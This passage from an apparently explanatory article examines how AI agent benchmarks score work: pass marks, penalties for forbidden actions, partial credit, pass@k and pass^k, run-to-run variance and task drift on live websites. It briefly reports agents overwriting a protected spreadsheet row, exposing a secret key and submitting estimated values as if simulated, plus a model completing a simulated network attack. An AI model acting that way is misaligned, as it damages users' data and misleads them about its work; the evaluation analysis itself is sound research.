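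That pass mark is lower than it looks. The researchers caused no errors in their main tests, so the formula sets robustness to 1. An agent that breaks no rule therefore starts with 0.2 and needs a completion score of only (0.75 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 69%, to pass. An agent that does nothing scores 20%, which isn't enough to pass but raises the averages.

Ye and colleagues recalculated the results with pass marks other than 0.75. At each mark, they ranked 14 models by the share of tasks each passed in all three trials, then used Kendall's correlation to compare that ranking with the one at 0.75. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and falls as more pairs of models swap places. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so if there are no ties, the number of swapped pairs can be calculated from the correlation.

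| Pass mark | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the ranking at 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Swapped pairs, of 91 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 12 |

The researchers call the ranking stable near their chosen pass mark, which is fair for marks from 0.70 to 0.80. At 0.90, about one pair of models in eight changes order. This hardly matters when comparing the best model with the worst, but it could matter when choosing between two models ranked next to each other. Scores can also change while the ranking stays the same. Raising the pass mark can only lower a model's pass rate or leave it unchanged, and a rank correlation doesn't show the size of any drop.

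Changing the weights indirectly moves the pass mark. If completion and robustness count for half each, an agent in a test without errors needs only 50% completion to pass. Under those weights, the ranking by passes has a correlation of 0.78 with the original, which means about ten pairs swap places. The ranking by average score has a correlation of 0.93, or about three swapped pairs. Averages are steadier here because they have no pass mark, so a small change in a trial's score has only a small effect.

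The top model also differs between the two measures. On the tasks that all 14 models attempted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, 81.4% against 80.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 passed 70.4% of the tasks in all three trials, against 67.8% for Sonnet 4.6.

### Counting disallowed behaviour

An evaluator also needs a rule for trials in which the agent reaches the right result by doing something the task forbids. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 trials but breaks a rule in ten of those passes. Its score is 60% if the evaluator ignores the violations, 50% if the evaluator counts those ten trials as failures, and about 56% (50 of 90) if the evaluator removes them. Removing them is fair only if the agent, using permitted means, would have passed them at about the same rate as the other 90.

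Claw-Eval's formula gives a trial zero if the agent takes even one forbidden action. Without one, an agent with a completion score of 90% scores 0.92 when the evaluators cause no errors. The benchmark has 125 rules that forbid actions, spread over 86 tasks. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", and the contact list has three people named Zhang. The agent must not write to any of them without first asking which Zhang is meant. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on this task in all three trials.

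Ye and colleagues deliberately treat minor and severe violations alike, arguing that an agent that takes one forbidden, irreversible action isn't "partially deployable". That is a good reason to give zero for deleting someone's calendar event, but a weaker one for closing a support ticket too early, since a colleague can reopen it. The researchers record the type of each violation, so others can apply milder penalties to the same runs.

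A gate also makes a grader's mistakes matter more, because one missed violation can raise a score from 0 to 0.92. Ye and colleagues gave a model judge the full conversations and the grading code and asked it to find violations. The judge missed 12 of the 27 that their rule-based check had caught. Human reviewers agreed with the rule-based check in all 12 cases, without knowing which system had flagged what.

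OSWorld 2.0 instead reports safety separately from the score and checks some tasks for harmful side effects. In one case, an agent uploaded a project as asked, but one of the project's files exposed a secret access key. Readers need both the score and the safety report to judge whether such an agent is fit for use.

### What partial credit makes visible

XLANG Lab chose partial credit because scoring only full completion gives a zero both to an agent that makes no progress and to one that does most of the work but skips a final check. The choice matters most on long tasks. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models compared fully completed any task longer than 163 minutes, though their partial scores stayed high.

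Partial credit is also less noisy, but this doesn't always make it better at detecting progress. If an agent attempts 100 copies of the ten-step task once each, and its success rate per step improves from 50% to 70%, its average progress rises by about 13 points, which is 4.4 times the standard error of the difference. Full completion rises by less than 3 points, or 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain the rise. If the agent improves from 90% to 95% per step, the rise is 3.5 times the standard error with partial credit and 3.7 times with full completion. Partial credit therefore has a large advantage on tasks that the agent almost never finishes, but the advantage is gone by the time the agent finishes a third of them.

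Small grading errors lower a partial score less than they lower a full-completion rate. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints, and each wrongly rejects correct work 0.5% of the time, independently of the others. A perfect agent's partial score would average 99.5%, but its full-completion rate would fall to about 87%, because a single wrong rejection fails the whole task. The graders still need checking. Newer benchmarks have added graded rubrics and model judges, and Dong and colleagues point out that each added judge also has to be validated.

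An older dispute about language models involved the same arithmetic. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which seemed absent in smaller models and seemed to appear suddenly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often came from the metric. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of correct digits less than doubles, but the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 59%.

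Partial credit can therefore show an ability developing before the rate of full completion rises. An agent whose success rate per step rises from 50% to 70% still finishes almost no tasks, but a further rise to 95% would let it finish 60% of them. This is a reason to count steps when the ability could be dangerous, as the UK AI Security Institute does with a 32-step simulated cyberattack. However, the jump is still real for users, even if it depends on the choice of metric. An answer with one wrong digit is still wrong, and someone who needs finished work will see the agent go from nearly useless to useful over a short period.

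### When is half a job worth something?

Half-finished work can be worse than no work. In an OSWorld 2.0 task about purchase orders, GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row of a spreadsheet instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Someone has to notice the damage and restore the row before adding the purchases.

Partial credit can also reward unreliable work. In one task from Agents' Last Exam, the agent had to simulate the injection moulding of a plastic part and report pressures, forces and times. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.6%, even though it had estimated some of the values instead of taking them from a completed simulation. The grader could compare each number with a hidden reference, but an engineer who received the file would have to run the simulation again to find out which numbers were right.

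In other cases a person can finish the job. METR's rough repair times for its 18 software tasks suggest that a score of zero undervalues some patches that fail the tests, because fixing them would still be quicker than starting again. Neither rule measures this benefit directly. A better measure here is the time saved, which is the time a person would need to do the whole job minus the time needed to check and repair the agent's version.

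Scoring by the share of checkpoints passed suits tasks whose parts are useful separately. If an agent labels 180 of 200 photographs correctly, a score of 90% describes the result well, provided someone can tolerate or find the other 20. Scoring only full completion suits agents that will work unattended, or tasks whose parts are useful only together, like the train ticket.

A gate is appropriate when one failure makes everything else irrelevant, as a collision does in the cutting task. It is harder to defend when the precondition is a formality. Another task in Agents' Last Exam requires the agent to turn an orchestral recording into a printed score, a music file and a screenshot. The agent exported the music file, but without a confirmed printed score and screenshot, it received zero and the grader did not compare any notes. A missing printed score is a serious fault, but a missing screenshot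 alone would also have led to zero.

A pass mark needs evidence that users accept work above it and reject work below it. Ye and colleagues compared their model judges with people on 300 individual rubric items and found exact agreement on 95%. That supports the scores but not the choice of 0.75 as the pass mark. To justify a pass mark, evaluators could ask people which finished tasks they would accept and set τ at the score where acceptance begins.

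Publishing both measures takes almost no extra work, because anyone who has the partial score of every trial can count how many equal 1. Nobody can work out the partial scores from a list of passes and fails, because the list doesn't show how close the failed trials came.

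## What does a score mean when the agent gets several attempts?

A score depends on how many attempts the agent gets at each task and how the evaluator combines them. Three successes in five attempts at the train-ticket task score 60% under the usual average, 100% if one success is enough, and 0% if all five must succeed.

### What pass@k and pass^k measure

Let p be the agent's chance of completing a task in one attempt, and suppose that one attempt doesn't affect the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

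pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that every attempt succeeds is

pass^k = p^k

If p is 60%, pass@5 is 99% and pass^5 is about 8%. With a single attempt, both formulas give p, which is pass@1.

For a benchmark of N tasks, the evaluator works out each task's figure and then takes the average:

pass@k = (1/N) × Σ[1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

pass^k = (1/N) × Σ(p_i^k)

According to Milletarì and Kundu's *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), putting the benchmark's average success rate into the one-task formula generally gives a different answer. Two invented agents show how large the difference can be. A "fixed" agent always solves the same half of the tasks and never the other half, while a "coin-toss" agent has a 50% chance of solving each task. Both have a pass@1 of 50%.

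Extra attempts don't change the fixed agent's score, which is 50% on both pass@5 and pass^5. The coin-toss agent has a 1/32 chance of failing a given task five times in a row and the same chance of succeeding five times in a row, so its pass@5 is about 97% and its pass^5 is about 3%. Any agent with a pass@1 of 50% must have a pass@5 between 50% and about 97%, and a pass^5 between about 3% and 50%.

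Real agents fall in between. The table adds two pairings of model and harness from Bjarnason and colleagues' ten-run experiment on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview is a version of the Qwen3-32B model trained for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral.

| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (invented) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin-toss (invented) | 3% | 50% | 97% |
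| DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in the nano-agent harness | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

A publisher could quote three scores for DeepSWE-preview from the same runs: 15.5% (pass^5, where all five attempts must succeed), 34.4% (pass@1, a single attempt) or 52.9% (pass@5, where at least one of five must succeed). If the model had a 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 below 1%. The real figures are much closer together because it solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Across the twelve combinations tested, the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 was 24.9 points.

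An agent's overall score can be steady even if its results on individual tasks vary a lot. *AgentLens: Production-Assessed Trajectory Reviews for Coding Agent Evaluation* (2026), a separate project from Sahoo and colleagues' tool of the same name, repeated one set-up five times on 32 test cases. The set-up's overall quality score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But only 15 cases passed every time, a pass^5 of 47%. Another 16 passed some times and failed others, and one always failed, so 97% of cases passed at least once (pass@5).

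The choice of measure can also decide whether a new model looks like an improvement. Milletarì and Kundu compared the Qwen-3.8-27B model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks, such as handling bookings and bank customers' requests. Training raised pass@1 by about 9 points. The difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant at five attempts and had almost vanished at 20, while pass^k improved more noticeably. The researchers conclude that training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

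### Estimating the two measures from a few trials

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators estimate both measures from n trials at a task, of which c succeeded. Imagine drawing k of the n trials at random. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of these, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. The estimates are therefore

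pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The five trials of the ticket task, three of them successful, form ten possible pairs. Nine pairs contain at least one success, so the estimate for pass@2 is 90%. Three pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for pass^2 is 30%. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the pass@k estimator in 2021, and τ-bench introduced the one for pass^k in 2024.

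Milletarì and Kundu show that putting the observed rate c/n into the one-task formulas makes pass^k too high on average, because it allows the same trial to be counted twice. If the coin-toss agent gets five trials per task, this method gives an average pass^5 of 11%, while the estimator above averages the true value of 3.1%.

An unbiased estimate is correct only on average, and for one task it can be far off when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight trials out of ten. The formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. With ten trials, the estimate of pass^8 for one task can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. Averaging over many tasks reduces the error, but a reliable estimate for a single task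 needs many more than k trials.

The estimator also requires each trial to be a separate attempt at the whole task. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the mistake of setting n to the number of unit tests run on one solution and c to the number that passed. A solution that passes four of ten tests then gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes two of five gets 100%, even though both failed the task. In simulated data for three invented agents, scores averaged 96.6% with this mistake and 4.2% when calculated correctly.

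Jiang and colleagues call this "current practice", but they show it only in their own benchmark's software and don't name another benchmark that does it. The name of their replacement, "reliability@k", is misleading because the metric doesn't measure whether an agent succeeds every time. It uses the same formula as pass@k with the correct n, so it still rewards an agent for succeeding once in k attempts.

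### Who picks the successful attempt?

pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, but a user who receives five patches still has to find the good one. In a benchmark, the hidden grader does this. Outside a benchmark there is no hidden grader, so the choice has to come from tests the user can run, a model trained to pick good attempts, or a vote among the attempts.

The share of tasks for which the user receives a correct result is pass@k × q, where q is the chance of picking a successful attempt when there is at least one. DeepSWE-preview has a pass@5 of 52.9%. Choosing at random among its five attempts gives 34.4%, the same as making one attempt, so q is 65%. A selector with a q of 80% would raise the result to about 42%, still well below the pass@5.

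Visible tests work well if they reject most incorrect attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of being correct, correct attempts always pass the tests, and incorrect ones pass 20% of the time. About 44% of attempts then pass, and 68% of those are correct. With five attempts, the chance that at least one is correct (pass@5) is 83%, but a user who takes any attempt that passes the tests gets a correct result only 64% of the time. More attempts raise pass@k towards 100%, but the user's chance never exceeds 68%, so better tests would help the user more than further attempts.

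A trained selector has the same limit, which depends on how often it picks a bad attempt over a good one. A selector that is accurate on one kind of task may not be accurate on another, so an evaluator should measure its accuracy on the tasks in question.

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as a number or the name of a train. It works less well for patches, since two correct patches rarely have the same text. If each attempt gives either the correct answer or the same wrong one, a majority vote over five attempts raises a 70% success rate to 84% but lowers a 30% rate to 16%. When wrong answers differ from each other, the correct answer can win with fewer than half the votes.

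A harness can build any of these methods into the agent by making five attempts internally and submitting one. The score is a genuine pass@1 for the whole system, as long as the selector has no access to the hidden grader's verdicts. The reported cost should include all five attempts. If the system is compared with an agent that makes one attempt, the difference in their scores includes the benefit of a larger budget.

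Repeated attempts also magnify a grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader passes 5% of bad work, and its errors on different attempts are independent. An agent that fails every attempt would still score 40% on pass@10. If the grader instead fails 5% of good work, a perfect agent would score only 60% on pass^10. An error rate that barely affects pass@1 can therefore make pass@10 or pass^10 useless.

### Publishing the best of several whole runs

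A publisher can also run the whole benchmark several times and report the best run. This usually raises the score much less than choosing the best attempt at each task. Suppose the coin-toss agent attempts 500 tasks five times each. It scores about 97% if the evaluator takes the best attempt at every task, but about 52.6% on average if the evaluator takes the best of the five whole runs, because good and bad luck largely cancel out within each run. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends that published results separate a typical attempt from the best one a budget allowed.

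If run scores roughly follow a bell curve, the expected best score is

average + e × standard deviation

where e grows with the number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues tested their twelve sets of ten runs for this shape, and eleven were consistent with it. Their median standard deviation was 1.5 points. The last column shows the coin-toss agent on a benchmark with only 100 tasks, where the standard deviation is 5 points.

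| Runs to choose from | e | Expected gain, standard deviation 1.5 | Expected gain, standard deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 | 9.3 |

The gain from taking the best run grows quickly over the first few runs and slowly after that. For Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, the average was 23.9% and the best of ten runs was 26.4%. This 2.5-point gain is close to the 2.2 points that the formula predicts from the model's standard deviation of 1.4.

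*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can make whole programs run faster, publishes three full rounds for each of eight agents. The top agent, Hy4-Preview, scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%. Its reported score is 36.5%, which uses the median of the three attempts at each task. Publishing each agent's best round instead would favour agents whose scores vary more. The best round is 2.2 points above an agent's mean on average, and 4.3 points above it for Hy4-Preview. Using the best round would also rank GLM-5.3-Flash above Grok 4.6 (29.1% against 27.5%), although Grok 4.6 has a slightly higher average (26.2% against 25.6%).

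Still, the overall ranking was fairly stable. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, and only agents ranked close together swapped places.

Choosing the best of several settings is harder to judge, because some settings really are better. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% in nano-agent with its recommended randomness and 20.4% with randomness set to zero. With ten runs each, that difference is far too large to be luck. But if a publisher tries five equally good prompts once each, the highest score will be on average 1.7 points above the true score, assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The publisher can avoid this bias by running the chosen setting again and publishing only the new result.

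Small tests make this kind of choice especially risky. Jiang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with two different agent names in its instructions, giving it eight attempts at each of ten tasks under each name. Their measure of at least one success was 98.8% under one name and 79.3% under the other, a gap equivalent to about two tasks. They suspect the name mattered, but ten tasks are too few to rely on that explanation. A publisher could easily have reported only the higher figure.

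### How many runs does it take to detect a small gain?

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs by the same agent token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and found that the runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the record. In one task from Django, a Python web framework, two runs of Qwen3-32B with randomness set to zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". One run went on to search a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the code. The other searched the whole folder and fixed the problem. This is a single example, and the different wording may not have caused the different result.

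If two agents are equally good and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, one run of each will show a gap of at least 2 points about a third of the time. To detect a true difference of Δ with an 80% chance of success, at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The table shows the results for the smallest, median and largest σ that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

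| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. At the median σ, detecting a 1-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes 18,000 runs per agent. Few teams can run that many, so they would do better to treat such a difference as a tie. One run of each task is usually enough to detect a 10-point gain.

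In a single run reported in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one set-up led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, with a lead of 0.300 on one task. With repeated measurement, the difference fell to 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, so it could have been zero.

More runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the agent's luck. They don't show how the agent would do on tasks that the benchmark happens to leave out. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources. For N tasks with n trials each, the variance of the average score is

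V_tasks / N + V_runs / (N × n)

V_tasks measures how much the agent's chance of success, p, varies from task to task, and V_runs is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt. Extra trials per task shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both.

In a simulation of 20 tasks whose success chances were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average score over 20 attempts per task was 48.3%. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, while grouping them by task gives 7.3 points. For 20 tasks like these, the formula predicts a standard error of about 11 points with one attempt per task, 7 with 20 attempts and 6.5 with unlimited attempts. An evaluator who can run more trials should therefore usually run them on new tasks, if the aim is to predict performance on similar work.

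If the aim is only to measure the agent on these 20 tasks, the standard error is 2.0 points, and the pooled figure of 2.5 is too large. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of models that write code, also found in real results that pooled intervals were typically about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set of problems. When the researchers compared neighbouring models on the leaderboard correctly, they couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs at the 95% level, including those within the top three.

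Milletarì and Kundu's formula assumes that the benchmark's tasks are a random sample of the work in question. Benchmark makers often choose tasks because a program can grade them, and more trials can't correct for that.

Averages can also hide tasks on which a new version got worse. In Milletarì and Kundu's banking scenario, training raised the average by 14.5 points, but the observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those falls were chance, since only 46 tasks changed, in either direction, by clearly more than noise. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests for such changes by marking a task as consistently solved only if every trial succeeds, then counting how many tasks gained or lost that status under the new version. A standard paired test shows whether the gains outnumber the losses by more than chance would explain. Both versions attempt the same tasks,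 so differences in difficulty don't distort the comparison.

### When are retries fair?

Retries are fair when checking a result is quick and a failed attempt does no harm. An agent with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed. If it succeeds a quarter of the time and a check takes 3.5 minutes, as it did for METR's maintainers, the user spends about 14 minutes checking. Retrying may be worthwhile if the work would otherwise take an afternoon, but it isn't if each check takes an hour or each failed attempt buys a non-refundable ticket.

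Retries can also make sense in research, where one good idea is enough. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) asked agents to improve machine-learning methods for scientific problems, and it treats its tests as a search for discoveries rather than a ranking. On one problem, the gain depended on a non-obvious change to the model's training objective, which Claude Opus 4.6 found in two of four runs. The estimator gives a 50% chance of finding it with one run and 83% with two. Improvements that needed only routine engineering were much more consistent across runs.

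One success can also be enough for someone who wants to cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, a form of partial credit. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

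An agent that succeeds in three of ten attempts has a pass@1 of 30% but an estimated pass@3 of 71%. With six successes in ten, the estimated pass@3 is 97%. Pass@3 matters to an attacker who can try three times, and a pass^3 near zero would not reassure the defender. However, AISI's simulated network has no active defenders, and triggering alarms carries no penalty. On a defended network, a failed attempt could alert the security team and make the next one harder, so the attempts would no longer be independent.

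Ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60% for a score of 3 out of 10, and about 31% to 83% for 6 out of 10. Two versions that each succeed about half the time would differ by three or more successes in roughly a quarter of comparisons. The increase from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence on its own, but the newer version is probably better, since it also completed a second simulated network that the earlier one had failed to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also has two published results on the 32-step attack, 2 out of 10 in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and 3 out of 10 in AISI's May post.

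In customer service, by contrast, each customer expects the agent to get it right the first time, and a wrong refund or cancellation may be hard to reverse. τ-bench introduced pass^k to measure how consistently an agent handles the same request. An agent with a 90% success rate on a request will correctly serve eight customers with that request in a row only 43% of the time. To reach 90% for all eight, it would need a success rate of about 98.7% per customer. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average looks strong.

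Measuring only pass@k can hide a serious loss of consistency. When Ye and colleagues switched on Claw-Eval's deliberate tool errors, pass@3 stayed fairly stable, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. The agents could usually still complete a task at least once in three attempts, but they succeeded less often in all three. More reasoning improved consistency for some models but not others. On the general office tasks, moving from a low to a high reasoning budget raised pass^3 by 23.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by at most 3.7 for GPT-5.4.

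pass^k doesn't replace pass@1, even in customer service. If 1,000 customers bring a typical mix of requests, the expected number of failures depends only on pass@1, so the fixed agent and the coin-toss agent would each fail about 500 of them. What pass^k adds is a sign of whether the company can plan for the failures. It could send the requests that the fixed agent never handles to human staff and leave the rest to the agent. With the coin-toss agent, it would have to check every conversation.

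## How do scores decay as websites and online tools change?

The formulas for repeated attempts assume that the agent faces the same task every time. This is reasonable for five attempts on one afternoon, but not for two tests of a live website six months apart. In that time, changes to the site may make a task harder, easier or impossible, or alter its correct answer. This change in the task, called task drift, can raise or lower the score of an agent that hasn't changed.

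### How a working task breaks

Past dates are the simplest cause. If the train-ticket task named Friday 12 June 2026, nobody could complete it from 13 June onwards. For *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) moved the dates in 64 of WebVoyager's hotel and flight tasks forward by three years. New dates can change a task's difficulty, since a hotel night on Saturday 16 December 2023 becomes a Wednesday in 2026. Every task moved to December 2026 will also have expired again by January 2027. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists the short life of such tasks among the limits of training agents on live websites.

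A site can also remove a page or feature that the task needs. If the railway stops selling refundable tickets online, the ticket task becomes impossible even if its date is current.

A redesign often leaves the task possible but breaks the grader. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) grades agents by "key nodes", the pages or actions that every valid route must include. It identifies most of these by web address, because an address is more likely to survive a redesign than a button's position in the page's code. The fault that Zhu and colleagues found in OSWorld's Chrome tasks came from graders that relied on outdated page elements.

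Prices and other facts change even when a website isn't redesigned, which makes stored answers wrong. *WebFovea* (2026) reports on 100 public tasks from WebRetriever, a live-site benchmark that appeared only a few months earlier. In 13 of them, the reference answer didn't match the site, either because the data had changed or because the answer had used a different definition from the start, such as global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20. Only the changes in data count as drift. Careful design reduces the problem but may not remove it. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes a benchmark whose makers tried to avoid tasks that depend on the date or on any single website, but 20 of its tasks still rely on reference data from websites.

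Bot checks can also stop agents, and they caused some of the broken AssistantBench tasks in Dong and colleagues' audit. Whether a check stops an agent can depend on who runs the test. Pham-Dinh and colleagues ran WebVoyager's 43 Cambridge Dictionary tasks twice and removed the site because 93% of the 86 trials ended with a report of a bot check. *RMSWeb* (2026) kept the same 43 tasks but ran them separately, without the setting that identified its browser as desktop Chrome, because the site's defences had reacted to that setting. Pham-Dinh and colleagues' browser did identify itself as desktop Chrome, which may explain the difference, although their network may have played a part.

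Testing itself can trigger the checks. Pham-Dinh and colleagues saw more of them as requests from one address increased, so on Online-Mind2Web they waited two minutes between trials on the same site. Results also varied by location when Pan and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on 104 live tasks with the same operating system and browser in three countries. It completed 21.2% from Singapore, 16.5% from the United States and 8.65% from the United Kingdom. The US and UK results differ by only about eight tasks, so chance may explain some of that gap.

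### Tools and judges that disappear

Agents that work through programming interfaces face the same problem, because the company behind an interface can change it, charge for it or withdraw it. The best-known case is ToolBench, a 2023 benchmark that used more than 16,000 interfaces from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. The benchmark's makers controlled none of them. In 2024 Zhicheng Guo and colleagues reran earlier agents and got lower pass rates than the published ones, because many of the interfaces had stopped working properly. Their result is evidence of the risk, but it doesn't measure how often today's interfaces fail.

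The grader can also depend on an outside interface. WebVoyager's official judge was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI has since retired, so nobody can repeat the original grading exactly. Evaluators have switched to GPT-4o, but they use it in different ways. Pham-Dinh and colleagues give it the last 15 screenshots of a trial, *RMSWeb* gives it the last four, and *Surfer 2* gives it the last five and takes a majority vote over three verdicts. None of these teams measured how much changing the judge affected the scores. The effect could be large, as it was when the model behind WebJudge changed.

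Search engines are another outside tool. *Surfer 2* sent all of WebVoyager's Google-dependent tasks to Bing to avoid access blocks, but the same search may be harder on one engine than on the other.

### Three different kinds of decay

People use "decay" for three separate problems, and each has a different effect on a score.

First, a task can become impossible. This lowers every agent's score, and even a perfect agent can no longer reach 100%.

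Second, a task can stay possible while its correct answer changes. If the benchmark keeps the old answer, an agent that reads the current page fails, while one that remembers the old answer from its training data passes without looking at the page. A stale answer can therefore lower scores and favour agents that did less work.

Third, an agent's finished output can go out of date. Suppose an agent correctly recommends the £55 ticket on Monday, and that fare sells out on Thursday. The recommendation is now useless, even though the agent made no mistake and the task is no harder. This affects users who wait before acting on the agent's work and evaluators who wait before grading it.

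### When drift raises a score

Drift can also make a task easier, most clearly when the answer appears online. Researchers publish tasks with worked solutions, and users discuss them on forums, so an agent that can search may find the answer without doing the task. METR had to exclude trials of this kind from its August 2025 study. New pages that state answers could also help a crude agent like the one Xue and colleagues built to search Google, although their result doesn't show how many answers appeared after WebVoyager's release.

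A site change can make a task easier, for example by adding a "refundable only" filter that saves the agent from opening every fare. A task can also become easier when what the agent was asked to find is no longer available. According to *RMSWeb*, the original grading rules for WebTailBench, a set of 609 web tasks, accept a valid booking search that finds no matches. If a hotel sells out, the agent only has to search correctly and report that nothing is available. The rule is sensible because the agent did all it could, but the task no longer tests whether the agent can complete a booking form.

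Evaluators can raise scores when they repair outdated tasks. *Emergence WebVoyager* gives an example from Skyvern, a company that makes a web agent. One task was to find a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating, which could require going through several pages of results. Skyvern changed the requirement to at least 4.5 stars. An agent can meet the new requirement more quickly, so a higher score on the edited set doesn't show that the agent has improved.

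### How quickly do tasks expire?

Several teams have counted tasks that no longer work. Their counts range from about 1% to 47%, largely because they counted different things.

| Benchmark | When counted | Tasks checked | Result | What counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 2024, about a year after release | 780 | 96 (12%) | No longer possible on the live site | Pan and colleagues |
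| Mind2Web-Live | After three months | 542 | 7 (1.3%), plus 11 (2.0%) | Expired, plus those whose recorded steps had changed | Pan and colleagues |
| Mind2Web | 2025 | 650 | 47% | Invalid, or reference steps out of date | Xue and colleagues |
| WebVoyager | August 2026 | 643 | 55 (8.6%) | Outdated, and new dates would not help | *RMSWeb* |
| WebVoyager | October 2026 | 643 | 107 (16.6%) | 48 impossible, 43 on a blocked site, 16 with old wording | Pham-Dinh and colleagues |
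| WebRetriever | October 2026 | 100 | 16, and 13 | Site unreachable, and reference answer wrong or differently defined | *WebFovea* |

The first and third rows, which show 12% of Mind2Web's tasks as outdated after one year and 47% after two, are not directly comparable. Pan and colleagues removed tasks that mentioned specific dates or times before drawing their sample, so their 12% omits the tasks most likely to expire. Xue and colleagues sampled from the whole benchmark and used a broader criterion, so their 47% includes tasks that an agent can still do by a different route from the one recorded in 2023. An outdated route matters if a benchmark compares an agent's steps with the recording, but not if it checks only the result.

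If 12.3% of the remaining tasks expired each year, about 23% would be gone after two years. The other 24 percentage points of the 47% could come from dated tasks, outdated routes or faster change in the second year. The two studies' results don't show how much each cause contributed.

Pan and colleagues found a lower rate. Seven of 542 tasks expired in three months, which would mean about 5% a year, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 3% to 10%. These tasks had just passed a review that removed expired and ambiguous ones, so they may have been less likely to expire than most.

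The count of 55 WebVoyager tasks in *RMSWeb* probably dates from 2024, not 2026. *RMSWeb* describes its task set as based on Browser Use's, and *Emergence WebVoyager* reports that Browser Use's makers excluded 55 tasks in 2024 as "impossible". *Emergence WebVoyager* argues that many of those tasks were just difficult. If that is right, removing them raised the score by making the test easier, and some of the 55 are not evidence of drift.

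Other evaluators used different task lists. *Surfer 2* tested 590 of the 643 tasks. Pham-Dinh and colleagues started from a 595-task set that earlier projects had used, then removed the Cambridge Dictionary tasks. They removed the last 16 tasks because they had run them with the original 2023–24 wording although an updated version existed, not because a website had failed. So "WebVoyager" can mean 536, 588, 590, 595 or 643 tasks, and two scores with that label may come from different tests.

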